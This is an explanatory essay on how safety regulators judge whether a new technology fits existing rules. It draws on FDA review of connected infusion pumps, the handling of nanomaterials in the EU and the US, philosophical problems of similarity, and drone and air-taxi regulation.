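# How safety regulators decide whether a new technology fits existing frameworks

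## The decision and the agencies that make it

Safety regulators are public agencies that set and enforce conditions on products and activities that can injure people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, medical devices and most food, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees power reactors. A framework is the set of statutes, rules, standards and review procedures that an agency uses to regulate a class of products. The people who wrote it had certain products in mind. When a company proposes a product they did not foresee, the agency has to decide whether the framework is adequate without changes. It can err by overlooking a hazard that its rules do not control, or by writing new rules for a hazard that the old ones would have controlled.

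Much of a framework applies only when some fact about a product, called the trigger, brings it into effect. The trigger may be the purpose for which the maker sells the product, its weight, its ingredients, or a change since the agency last reviewed it. For many medical devices already on sale in the United States, a change triggers a new review if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". A company that makes such a change may not sell the changed device until FDA has cleared it. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains the quoted phrase, which comes from the regulation, to manufacturers. A 510(k) is the file a company sends to FDA to get a device cleared by comparison with one already on the market.

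In premarket review, an agency examines a product before anyone may sell or use it. After sale, it supervises the product through inspections, injury reports and recalls. Most frameworks use both, and a product that avoids premarket review is usually still supervised after sale. FDA leaves many design changes to the manufacturer's own quality system, under which the company must test the change, approve it and keep records that an FDA investigator can ask to see. Before sale, the company must persuade the agency to allow the product, whereas after sale the agency must notice that something is wrong, and by then patients are using the product.

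### Coverage, adequacy and technical novelty

Arguments about new technology often confuse three questions. Coverage is whether the wording of existing law reaches the technology. Adequacy is whether existing rules, once applied, control the hazards it brings. Technical novelty is how far the engineering departs from what came before, which can affect the answers to the other two questions but does not determine them. *Advanced materials and modified mosquitoes* (Bowman, Stokes and Trump, 2017) puts coverage and adequacy in the order in which regulators usually face them: does the technology fall within an existing framework, and if so, is that framework good enough?

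Suppose a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, has been on the market for years. Nurses set the dose on its keypad. The maker now adds a radio link and a handheld controller so that a nurse can change the dose from the corridor.

A drug pump controlled by short-range radio instead of a keypad is clearly covered by the existing rules, because it is still a machine for giving drugs to patients. The technology is not very new either, since short-range radio is old and cheap. The harder question is whether the rules are adequate. Suppose they require tests that a keypad pump delivers the dose on its display and sounds an alarm when the line blocks. The radio-controlled pump could pass all of these tests and still run at the wrong rate because the signal dropped halfway through a command, or because the pump obeyed somebody else's transmitter.

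Small changes to the example change the answers. If the maker leaves out the radio and instead fits a drive mechanism that no pump has used before, an engineer would call the product new, but the old tests may be enough, because measuring the delivery will show whether the drive pushes too much or too little drug. If an outside company writes a phone app that sends commands to the pump, the hazard is much the same as with the handheld controller, but it is unclear whether the existing rules cover the app. Someone has to decide whether an app on the patient's own phone is a medical device and whether the company that wrote it is a device manufacturer.

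Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds, which divide fairly well into problems of coverage and problems of adequacy. Uncertainty about how a rule applies is a coverage problem, and a rule that covers too much or too little is mostly one too. Obsolete rules and the need for special laws where none exist are adequacy problems. She also explains that novelty alone is a poor guide to whether a technology will cause legal problems, because these tend to come from technologies that let people do something they could not do before. Many inventions do not do this, and the electric can opener, for example, required no change in the law.

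A rule can cover a technology without being adequate for it, because rules are written for an imagined setting. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, describes how a change in technology, or in how people use it, can alter that setting and so defeat the rule's purpose. For the pump, the imagined setting was a nurse at the bedside, using the keypad and watching the patient. The rule still applies in full to a pump with a radio link, even though the nurse is no longer in the room.

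Adequacy is usually the harder of the two legal questions. Smismans and Stokes observe in *Innovation Types and Regulation* (2017) that a technology is rarely if ever so new that no law applies to it. A claim that a product is "unregulated" is therefore worth checking, since it often means the speaker thinks the existing regulation is poor.

### What an agency can conclude

An agency may decide that it has no authority over the technology. Patients using the phone app would then have only the protection of general law, such as a suit for negligence, until another agency or the legislature acts. The agency may instead apply its existing rules unchanged, so that the wireless pump undergoes the same tests as the keypad pump. It may keep the pump in its old category but add conditions, such as proof that the pump keeps working safely when the signal fails. Or it may conclude that the product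 needs a category of its own or new legislation.

FDA created a new category for a device similar to the invented pump. Its 2022 order, *Medical Devices; General Hospital and Personal Use Devices*, covers infusion pumps that take commands from external digital controllers. The order lists risks common to all pumps, such as inaccurate delivery and blocked lines, and several specific to connected ones: lost communication, commands that conflict with those already in the pump, insecure data, and no way of telling which part of a linked system caused a wrong dose. Makers must show that therapy stays safe when the connection fails, for example because the pump returns to a pre-programmed rate. The pump must also record the commands it receives.

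Such a pump started in the highest device class, which requires full premarket approval. US law automatically puts any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 in this class, whatever its actual risk. The device stays there until FDA moves it to a lower class or finds it equivalent to a device that does not need that approval. Once FDA has created a category, the first product in it can serve as the point of comparison for later ones, and their makers can use the less demanding 510(k) route.

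The line between "existing framework" and "new rules" is less clear than these outcomes suggest. FDA wrote new requirements for connected pumps using a power Congress gave it in 1997 for devices with no counterpart on the market. Someone could cite the pump as proof either that existing law can handle new technology or that new technology needs new rules. Two sides that seem far apart in such a dispute may agree about the statute and disagree only about the requirements beneath it.

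### Who decides, and in what order

The company often makes the first decision about whether a new technology fits an existing framework. When a manufacturer changes a device that FDA has cleared, FDA asks it to list every new or altered risk and use that list to decide whether to submit the change for review. If the manufacturer decides not to submit, it records its reasons and keeps them on file. It must compare the changed device with the version FDA last cleared, not with a later modified version, so that small changes cannot add up to a large one that FDA never reviews.

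FDA gives manufacturers little discretion over wireless links. It tells them that adding wireless communication to a device that had none is likely to require a new submission, especially when the link controls the device. Manufacturers have more discretion over other changes, and FDA concedes that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. Agency staff routinely see the changes that companies judged serious enough to submit. They see the rest only if an inspector asks for the file or something goes wrong, which will affect any attempt to count mistakes.

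Agency staff review a company's submission after the company has decided how its technology fits the existing rules, and they can reject that decision. For example, when a manufacturer submits a 510(k), FDA may find that the device is not equivalent to any existing one. Staff also write the guidance companies use, so they influence many decisions they never review.

Courts get involved when someone sues, such as a company that denies the agency has power over its product or a group that thinks the agency did too little. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks*, argues that American judges consider the state of the legislature as well as the words of the statute. When Congress has shown that it cannot legislate on a subject, they are more willing to let an agency stretch an old law, even though the old words fit the new problem poorly. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024),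 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading, so stretching an old law is probably riskier now.

Legislatures usually act last, and they sometimes intervene on small questions. In 2011 FDA published a draft revision of its advice on when a device change needs review. The National Law Review reports that the draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered FDA to withdraw it and start over. FDA issued the replacement in 2017 and said it intended no significant change of policy. The advice was guidance, which binds neither FDA nor the companies, but the industry knew that a small shift in the trigger for review changes how many products have to wait.

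### What the answer changes

Whether a technology fits an existing framework affects what evidence regulators consider. On the 510(k) route, FDA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to decide whether a new device is equivalent to an earlier one. Full premarket approval requires the company to show that its device is safe and effective in its own right. In the European Union, Smismans and Stokes explain, officials applying existing legislation to a new product typically rely on scientific experts' assessment of hazard and exposure. If new legislation is proposed, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must also assess economic, social and environmental effects and consult the people affected.

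Delay varies just as much. A company that decides its change needs no submission can go ahead once its own tests are done, while legislators have no deadline for passing a new statute. For a new category of device, the law gives FDA 120 days to answer a request. FDA received the request for the connected pump on 29 October 2018 and issued the order 108 days later, on 14 February 2019. That period excludes the time the company spent on testing and preparing its file.

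Depending on the regulatory route, the reviewer may be the company's engineers, agency staff, an expert committee, or elected members of a parliament. The public's chance to be heard grows roughly in that order. FDA classified the pump at one company's request, in an order addressed to that company, and published the rule in the official journal three years later. This seems tolerable for a pump. Smismans and Stokes argue that it is less tolerable for a technology that would force a society to trade some people's interests against others', and that such choices belong in open legislative debate. Their argument is more about democracy than safety, and a legislature may well handle a technical hazard worse than a committee of engineers would.

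### Why agencies start from the rules they have

Bowman and colleagues report that, across periods, countries and technologies, the approach regulators favour most is often the one already in place. They base this on experience and do not specify how often it holds. *The Case for Regulating Nanotechnologies* (Ngarize, Makuch and Pereira, 2013) provides independent support from one field. It reports that governments in the leading industrialised countries were relying mainly on existing environmental, health and safety rules to cover the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre.

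Legal authority explains much of how agencies make this decision, because an agency has only the powers that a legislature gave it. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) studied how US environmental and energy regulators applied old statutes to problems such as climate change. They found that the agencies weighed the need to act against the risk that a court would strike the action down. The agencies read their powers broadly in some cases and deliberately narrowed them in others. Starting from existing law can therefore be a bold choice, as it was when US regulators addressed greenhouse gases under a clean-air statute that Congress had last amended more than twenty years earlier.

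Slow legislation also gives regulators a reason to fit new products into existing rules. When Freeman and Spence wrote, Congress had not passed a major environmental statute in nearly a quarter of a century. They also cite a fifty-year period in which Congress rejected the communications regulator's appeals for a modern law. New products reach the market sooner than that, so a regulator that announces that the existing rules do not fit may remove the only protection available without having anything to replace it.

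The decision also depends on expertise. To write a new rule, officials must know which failures to test for, and with a young technology they may not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a 2007 report in which a subcommittee of FDA's Science Board warned that the agency could not effectively regulate products based on emerging science. The report is too old to describe FDA today, but other agencies can face the same difficulty. Officials who do not yet understand a hazard will borrow the tests they know, and their limited understanding makes it hard to see where those tests fall short.

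According to Smismans and Stokes, officials also have a self-interested reason to describe a new technology as a modest step from something familiar, since this spares them the search for wider evidence and the fight over a new law. In their study of nanotechnology, the European Commission saw the technology as such a step, while the European Parliament called for reform.

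## What makes a technology "incremental" or "unprecedented"

An agency treats a technology as incremental when it judges that the technology is similar enough to something already regulated for the same rules to cover it, and as unprecedented when it judges that the differences go beyond anything the rules were built for. Both judgements compare the technology with something older. Philosophers have found such comparisons hard to define precisely, and the same difficulties arose in how governments handled nanotechnology.

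### Likeness in what respect

Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things alike conveys almost no information until someone specifies how they are alike. Any two things share some property and no two share all of them, so a definition of "similar" that requires only one shared property covers every pair, while one that requires all properties to be shared covers none.

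Goodman showed that counting shared properties cannot measure how similar two things are. If a property is treated as the class of things that have it, any two things in a world of n things share exactly 2^(n−2) classes. In a world that contains only a keypad infusion pump, a radio-controlled pump and a teapot, the two pumps share two classes, one containing just the pumps and one containing all three objects. The keypad pump and the teapot also share two classes, so by this count the keypad pump is as similar to the teapot as it is to the other pump.

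Goodman agreed that weighing properties by importance would be better than counting them, but he objected that importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may sort the bags by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water dyed red. The first two look the most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

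A safety regulator's purpose is to prevent injury, which makes some similarities matter more than others. Goodman's argument is therefore less of a problem for regulators than for philosophers who wanted likeness to be a fixed fact about the world. It does count against a company or an agency that calls a product "similar" without saying in what respect. Goodman added that once someone names the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two pumps are similar in stopping safely when the signal drops means only that both stop safely when it drops, which an engineer can test.

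An agency that compares technologies in several respects must decide how to combine the results. Morreau (2010), in *Trouble with Overall Similarity*, argues that a useful overall score would need a balance, in which more similarity in one respect makes up for less in another, and that no such balance exists. He also requires that no single respect be a "dictator" with excessive influence over the total. But a safety agency may need a dictator. The radio-controlled pump can match the keypad pump in its drug, dose range, alarms and casing, and still injure a patient because of its radio control. If the agency added up the similarities, the harmless matches would outweigh this dangerous difference.

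### Which past cases to predict from

Officials compare a new product with old ones to predict how it will behave. Goodman argued that similarity alone can't settle predictions either, because whatever happens next will resemble the past in some way. If a few measurements of pressure against volume fall on a straight line, for example, they also fall on countless curves, each of which predicts a different next point.

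The reference class problem is the same difficulty expressed in terms of probability. A reference class is a group of past cases used to predict how a new case will behave, and every case belongs to many such groups. In a 2007 paper on the problem, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes how the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that this is a problem for all the main theories of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency.

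Suppose, with invented figures, that makers have recalled 2 in 100 modified infusion pumps and 10 in 100 devices to which they added a radio link. The radio-controlled pump belongs to both groups, so its predicted recall rate could be 2% or 10%. Narrowing the class to infusion pumps with a new radio link from this manufacturer would remove the conflict, but that class may contain only one pump, with no history. Broader classes have more data but ignore differences that may matter. An official who calls the pump incremental has in effect chosen modified infusion pumps as the comparison group, while one who calls it unprecedented has decided that no available group is good enough.

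*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across the whole set, though they cannot solve it for any one case. Such tools could help an agency that handles thousands of routine device changes, but they would be of little use to one facing the first product of its kind.

### The level of description

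Officials can describe a product as a material, a component, a system or a use, and that choice can determine whether it counts as new before anyone has examined its hazards. Take a sunscreen that contains titanium dioxide, a white mineral, in particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across. The compound is familiar, but the particles are much smaller than those in ordinary white pigment and may behave differently. If the maker sells the sunscreen as a spray instead of a cream, people may also breathe it in. An official who considers only the compound will find nothing new and overlook both the particle size and the possibility of inhalation.

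Smismans and Stokes draw on management research to show that novelty can be measured against many baselines. A product may be new to the world, to an industry, to one firm or only to its customers, and it may consist of familiar parts in a new arrangement. An agency that reviews parts one by one will tend to miss this last kind of novelty. In the radio-controlled pump, the danger of a lost command appears only when the pump and the radio are combined. Similar disputes arise over which "system" to analyse when a reactor gets digital controls, and over whether a new crop should be judged as a product or by the process that made it.

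No level of description is right for every purpose, but the type of hazard can help officials choose one. They should describe the product at the level where the harm would arise: the molecule for a poison that acts through its chemistry, the particle for a dust that scars the lungs, and the whole system for a lost signal. If several kinds of harm are plausible, officials will need more than one description.

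### The technical and the social dimension

Smismans and Stokes call the two ends of the scale "incremental" and "radical". Their "radical" is wider than "unprecedented", because a technology can qualify through either its science or its effects on the economy and society. They treat both as matters of degree. Even a small technical advance may create new markets or change how people live, while a large one may make little difference outside the laboratory. For example, an infusion pump could have an entirely new drive mechanism but deliver the same drugs to the same patients.

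Calling a technology "incremental" or "unprecedented" affects whether anyone proposes a new law. The more novel a technology seems, the harder it is for officials and companies to say how existing rules apply, and the stronger the case for reform looks. Smismans and Stokes want legislatures to debate such technologies but do not think each one needs a new statute. Policymakers can avoid the debate by describing a technology's benefits as radical and its engineering as incremental.

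The label also affects what evidence officials consider, because a technology that stays under existing law normally isn't subject to the EU's wider assessment of economic and social effects. Smismans and Stokes argue that this is backwards when uncertainty is high, because officials who know little about a technology have more reason to assess its effects broadly.

Third, the label affects whether authorities take precautions. Under the EU's precautionary principle, they may act against a serious possible harm before the science is conclusive. They must first try to identify the hazard, describe its effects, estimate exposure and characterise the risk, and they must compare the costs and benefits of acting. Afterwards they must gather more data and review the measure. A technology that officials call incremental will often seem too safe or too well understood to start this process. Calling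 it radical makes precaution more likely, but even then nobody has a continuing duty to study its social effects. Smismans and Stokes would have serious uncertainty on either dimension trigger the search for evidence. This would cover more technologies, but they do not say how an agency should decide when social uncertainty is serious enough, and almost any successful product has social effects that are hard to foresee.

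### Nanotechnology in the European Union

Nanotechnology is a good test of these ideas because manufacturers use nanoparticles for properties that larger pieces of the same material lack. The European Commission's *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials* (2008) concluded that existing law covered the risks "to a large extent" and could deal with them. Much of the reasoning was about the scope of existing laws. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, applies to every "substance", and a nanomaterial is a substance. Companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and at ten tonnes they must also write a safety report. A company that already sells a substance in bulk form and adds a nanoscale form must update its registration with the new form's properties and any extra precautions it needs.

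The Commission was much less sure that the existing rules were adequate. It warned that nanomaterials might bring new risks, "possibly involving quite different mechanisms of interference" with the bodies of people and other species. It conceded that scientists could not yet explain all their properties and risks, and that the test guidelines and tonnage thresholds might have to change. Companies were to test nanomaterials under the existing guidelines until there were specific ones for them.

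Parliament almost unanimously rejected the Commission's conclusion in April 2009. According to the European Parliament's *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, the official summary of the resolution, members held that the law could not address these risks while regulators lacked the data and methods to assess them. Parliament's environment committee had compared the existing rules to "trying to catch plankton with a cod fishing net". The comparison fits the tonnage thresholds, since a company could make 900 kilograms of a nanomaterial a year, an enormous number of particles, without having to register it. The EU could still restrict the substance at any quantity once it knew of a risk.

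Parliament's demands were milder than this language suggests. Smismans and Stokes describe Parliament as arguing that the law should treat nanomaterials as new substances. Bergeson (2009) reports in *European Parliament Urges the Labeling of Nanomaterials in Consumer Products* that Parliament, in its press release, asked the Commission only to evaluate whether this was needed and whether a simplified registration was needed below one tonne.

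In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials* (2009), the European Commission promised a review by 2011, agreed that the EU needed a definition of nanomaterials, and offered new rules only "where necessary". Parliament wanted labels to show every nanoscale ingredient, hazardous or not, because it thought consumers should know about them. The Commission replied that labels should show risks and hazards, but said it would examine the request further.

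Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so Parliament tried to add provisions on nanomaterials whenever an existing law came up for revision. It succeeded for food, cosmetics, electrical equipment and biocides (products that kill pests or germs). Cosmetics makers, for instance, must now notify the Commission before selling a product that contains nanomaterials. Calling the technology radical led to new clauses in existing laws but no separate nanotechnology statute.

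Smismans and Stokes accuse the Commission of "deliberate regulatory ignorance". Because the Commission treated nanotechnology as incremental, it proposed almost no new legislation, and so it carried out the wider assessment of social and economic effects only once, concerning medical devices. Meanwhile, its industrial policy promoted nanotechnology as a source of "radical breakthroughs" in medicine, energy and manufacturing.

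These two descriptions do not contradict each other, since a technology with familiar hazards can have large economic effects. The accusation is still partly fair, because the Commission predicted great social change but did not use its main formal procedure for examining it. The word "deliberate" is harder to justify. Smismans and Stokes infer the motive from the pattern, and suggest that earlier criticism over genetically modified organisms may have made the Commission wary. The Commission did fund technical research, committing nearly €50 million to the health, safety and environmental aspects of nanomaterials between 2004 and 2008.

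Parliament's own conduct further weakens the accusation. It had promised to assess the impact of any substantive amendment it proposed, but it assessed none of its amendments on nanomaterials. Smismans and Stokes suggest that it may have lacked time and money, or may not have considered the amendments substantive. Parliament called nanotechnology radical and still left the same gap in the evidence as the institution that called it incremental, so the label cannot fully explain the gap.

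### Nanotechnology in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts to make or import a "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on the agency's Inventory of chemicals in commerce. The statute defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity". In *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008), EPA concluded that a nanoscale form of a listed chemical with the same molecular identity is an existing chemical, regardless of particle size.

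EPA defines a substance's molecular identity by the types and number of its atoms, their bonds and their spatial arrangement. Diamond and graphite are therefore different chemicals, although both are pure carbon. Anatase and brookite, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, are also different chemicals, but a coarse powder and a nanoscale powder of the same crystal form are the same chemical. Some nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, may have no larger counterpart with the same molecular identity, and these count as new if they are not yet on the Inventory. Once EPA lists a substance, the listing covers every particle size. If a company notifies EPA of a coarse powder and EPA lists it, companies can then make a nanoscale version without filing a new-chemical notice.

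EPA acknowledged that the two forms might differ in their physical and chemical properties, and that a chemical's form might matter when the agency evaluated its risk. It limited the approach to the Inventory and said that it might proceed differently under other laws, such as the one on pesticides. The approach is a reasonable reading of the statute but a poor way to choose which materials to examine for danger, because the need for a notice depends on how chemists define a substance. EPA can require separate notices for two crystal forms that do the same harm, but only one notice for two particle sizes that do different harm.

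analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances* reports objections made at the time by two advisers to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a policy research programme. Andrew Maynard, its science adviser, said that EPA was ignoring evidence of differences between nanostructures with the same molecular identity. J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, said that the agency could not even identify which substances were nanomaterials. He thought EPA could deal with nanomaterials only through the statute's provisions on new uses of existing chemicals, which the agency's paper did not mention.

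EPA later partly addressed the complaint about identification with a 2017 rule that required companies to report once on nanoscale materials already in commerce. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists the required information, including production volumes, uses, exposures and any health and safety data the companies held. For this rule the agency did consider particle size, in combination with "unique and novel properties". Guidance from EPA (2017) gives the example of a pigment that adds blue tones only at the nanoscale, which counts as a unique and novel property. A property that the nanoscale form merely enhances does not qualify. Materials whose particles clump almost at once into pieces far larger than 100 nanometres do not qualify either.

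The same powder could therefore be an existing chemical for premarket review and a novel material for reporting under one statute. The 2017 test is closer to what a safety agency needs because it depends on how the material behaves. But a new shade of blue is evidence only that size changes the material's behaviour, and the change may be harmless. That is enough for a rule that collects information, and EPA said it did not intend the rule as a finding that nanoscale materials cause harm.

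### Whether the labels are only rhetoric

Smismans and Stokes argue that whether a technology is labelled "incremental" or "unprecedented" depends partly on how an institution chooses to interpret it, and that officials use these labels to justify decisions. A sceptic could go further and conclude that the labels describe only the speaker's preferred policy, not the technology.

The European documents partly support the sceptic. According to the Commission's summary of the 2009 resolution, Parliament warned of "quite different mechanisms of interference" with the body, a phrase the Commission had used a year earlier. Both institutions thought nanomaterials might be dangerous in new ways and said the science was incomplete. But the Commission would rely on existing law until evidence showed a gap in it, while Parliament would not accept that the law worked without data showing that it did.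 Their dispute was largely about who should bear the burden of proof, which measuring particles could not have settled.

The labels can still be right or wrong, because an agency can judge likeness by a cause of harm and then test it. Suppose workers might inhale a mineral dust, and the existing limit is a mass of dust per cubic metre of air. A sphere of diameter d has a surface area of 6/d per unit of volume, so smaller particles have more surface for the same mass. Grinding particles 1,000 nanometres across into particles of 10 nanometres gives a hundred times the surface and a million times as many particles. A laboratory can expose animals to both sizes at a range of doses and measure the inflammation in their lungs.

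If equal masses cause equal inflammation, the nanoscale dust is incremental for this harm and the old limit is adequate. If inflammation rises in proportion to surface area, the cause is familiar but the limit is far too high, and the agency can keep its framework and change the number. If the small particles also pass into the blood and damage another organ, a rule based on lung inflammation doesn't test for that damage, and "unprecedented" is a fair description. In each case, the label depends on an empirical finding. Goodman's objection no longer applies, because the comparison specifies the respect in which the dusts are alike or different, and the agency's purpose explains why that respect was chosen.

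This reply works only for harms that someone has thought to look for. It does not settle the social questions, and testing takes time, during which someone must still bear the consequences of the uncertainty. The choice of tests can also favour one answer. Companies that followed the Commission's 2008 instruction to use the existing guidelines could have found no problem with a material that harmed people in a way those guidelines did not measure.

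## Whether the legal definition covers the technology: drones, air taxis and driverless cars

EU chemicals law covers nanomaterials because they count as "substances", but this reading did not improve the law's tests or tonnage thresholds. American transport law depends on similarly broad words. The FAA has authority over "aircraft", and federal safety standards for cars specify where many controls and warnings must go in relation to the "driver". When a company builds an aircraft with nobody on board, or a car that no human drives, lawyers can often tell from the definition whether the old word applies, but it takes much longer to find out whether the rules that use the word still work.

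### A drone over a university campus

In October 2011, Raphael Pirker flew a small remotely controlled aircraft, a Ritewing Zephyr, around the University of Virginia to take photographs and video for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013, the agency ordered him to pay $10,000 under a regulation against operating "an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner". These details come from *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), a decision of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and hears appeals against FAA penalties.

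Pirker asked an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, to dismiss the case before any hearing on the facts. He argued that the Zephyr was a model aircraft and that the regulations on "aircraft" did not apply to models. Geraghty agreed in March 2014. He inferred that the FAA itself had excluded models from the definition, based on its 1981 voluntary safety advice for model flyers and its 2007 policy notice on unmanned aircraft. He also thought it absurd that, on the FAA's reading, a person who threw a paper plane or a balsa glider could be subject to federal aviation regulations.

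The board reversed the judge's decision in November 2014. The statute defines an aircraft as "any contrivance" invented, designed or used for flying, and the FAA's regulation is just as broad. Neither definition mentions size or a person on board. Pirker argued that people "use" an aircraft by flying in it, but the board replied that someone who flies a drone is also using it for flight. It added that the 1958 version of the statute had expressly included contrivances "hereafter invented", and that the FAA's own regulations treat kites and unmanned balloons as aircraft, although both have separate operating rules.

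The board sent the case back to the judge to decide whether Pirker had flown recklessly. In a statement after the ruling, the FAA maintained that he had and that the penalty should stand (FAA, 2014). Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation, so the judge never ruled on that question.

The board's reading of the definition is hard to fault. The case was also an easy test, because the regulation at issue forbids endangering people and, unlike many other aviation rules, doesn't depend on where the pilot is.

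### Rules for a pilot in the cockpit

Regulators wrote the general operating rules for pilots who sit in the aircraft and can see out of it. Pilots must watch for other aircraft and avoid them. They must generally stay at least 500 feet from people and buildings, and fly higher over towns. An aeroplane flying by day must carry enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes beyond its destination, and its airworthiness certificate must be on display at the entrance to the cabin or cockpit.

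A drone inspecting a roof fits these rules badly. It has no cabin in which to display a certificate, though this does not matter for safety. Its battery may last less than 30 minutes in total, which would make the fuel rule impossible to meet. The height rule would make the drone useless for the inspection and push it up towards the aeroplanes, which is worse than having no rule. The duty to watch for other aircraft still makes sense, but someone has to decide how a person on the ground can fulfil it.

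NTSB acknowledged that some provisions might not logically apply to recreational models, and noted that FAA could choose not to prosecute or could grant exemptions. Congress had already created a similar option in 2012, when it allowed FAA to approve some commercial drone flights before general rules were ready. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* reports that the agency had granted thousands of these permits by 2016. Each excused an operator from particular rules and set conditions in their place.

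The FAA replaced most of these permits in 2016 with Part 107, which covers drones weighing up to 55 pounds. According to AIN (2026), operators could fly by day and within their own sight, and needed a waiver or exemption to fly further. Keeping the drone in sight replaced the view from a cockpit, since a person who can see the drone can also see an aeroplane approaching it. Part 107 thus kept the purpose of the old collision rule but changed how operators meet it. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FAA amended the rules in 2021 to allow some flights over people and routine flights at night.

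In 2012 Congress forbade FAA to issue any new rule "regarding a model aircraft", a category that included hobbyists' drones. In 2015 the agency nevertheless required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register them. John Taylor, a model flyer, sued. FAA argued that federal law had always required owners to register every aircraft, and that the agency was only starting to enforce this for models. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the registration requirement was plainly a new rule and struck it down for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December.

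After the two cases, a hobbyist's drone counted as an aircraft, so the FAA could use its existing rules to punish the owner for reckless flying. But a different statute prevented the agency from writing new rules suited to the drone.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 itself soon proved a poor fit for some drone flights. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the line-of-sight limit as appropriate for the low-risk flights officials envisioned in 2016, but a serious restriction after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. Operators applied for permission to fly beyond line of sight, and Unmanned Airspace cites a government audit that put approvals for such flights at 26,870 in 2023. At that volume, the approvals functioned as a rule without going through the public notice and comment that a rule requires.

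In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The proposal ran to more than 700 pages and drew over 3,000 comments, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The rule would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and is meant for organisations rather than individual pilots, according to a comparison by AirData, which sells drone software. When drones of that size fly out of sight, nobody is watching for other aircraft, which is the hazard the line-of-sight limit had controlled.

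The proposed rule would move part of the burden of preventing collisions from drone operators to people who were already flying. Under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone, even though the drone may be small and hard to see. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft landing or taking off, for busy controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas. FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later found gaps in FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

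Part 108 was still unfinished in early December 2026, twelve years after the Pirker decision. Ryan reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since 10 July, and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. The FAA had already published the proposed rule eleven months late.

### The European categories

The European Union avoided some of this by sorting drone flights according to the risk of the operation. Its rules, in force since the end of 2020, set out three categories. Flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within sight and below 120 metres, and keep away from crowds. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, for which the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers flights such as those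 carrying passengers, and its requirements resemble those for crewed aviation.

The same drone can fall into different categories depending on how it is flown. A three-kilogram drone filming a farmer's field is in the open category, but if the operator flies it across a town, out of sight, the flight is in the specific category. Under the usual method of assessment, the operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to estimate the danger to them, and uses the airspace to estimate the danger to other aircraft. The two results together place the flight at one of six levels, and the operator must provide stronger evidence of safety at higher levels.

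The European rules regulate drones according to the risk of the flight, which is more closely tied to the cause of harm than whether the machine counts as an "aircraft". Applying the rules still requires judgement, because operators prepare their own risk assessments and national authorities may disagree about what evidence is enough. The rules also use simple weight and height limits where a full assessment would not be worthwhile. In the American system, Part 107 similarly sets conditions on the flight as well as the machine, and the proposed Part 108 takes population density into account. The main difference is that the European rules included a standard process for riskier flights from the start, while American operators had to ask to be excused from a rule.

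### Air taxis and the empty category

Air taxis are small aircraft, mostly electric, that take off and land vertically but cruise on wings. Nobody doubted that they were aircraft, but the FAA had to decide what kind, because that determines which design standards apply, who may fly them and whether they may carry paying passengers.

One option was to certify air taxis as small aeroplanes and add special conditions for their unusual features. The aeroplane category had a full set of rules, but they were written for a somewhat different machine. The other option was a category called powered-lift, which FAA had defined in 1997 for aircraft that depend mainly on engines to take off vertically and on wings to fly horizontally. FLYING's *DOT*, an account of a government audit, explains that this definition closely describes an air taxi, but that FAA had never written airworthiness or operating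 rules for the category.

FAA's managers preferred from 2018 to certify air taxis as aeroplanes, and in 2021 they tried to abolish the powered-lift category. In spring 2022, after some changes in senior staff, the agency reversed course and announced that it would certify air taxis as a "special class" of powered-lift aircraft. This means FAA assembles the requirements for each design from the standards for other aircraft and adds new ones where those fall short. AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria* gives one reason for the switch, which is that pilots would need suitable training for an aircraft that changes between helicopter and aeroplane flight. This is a good safety reason, because an aeroplane pilot may never have hovered, and classifying the aircraft as an aeroplane would have made that easy to overlook.

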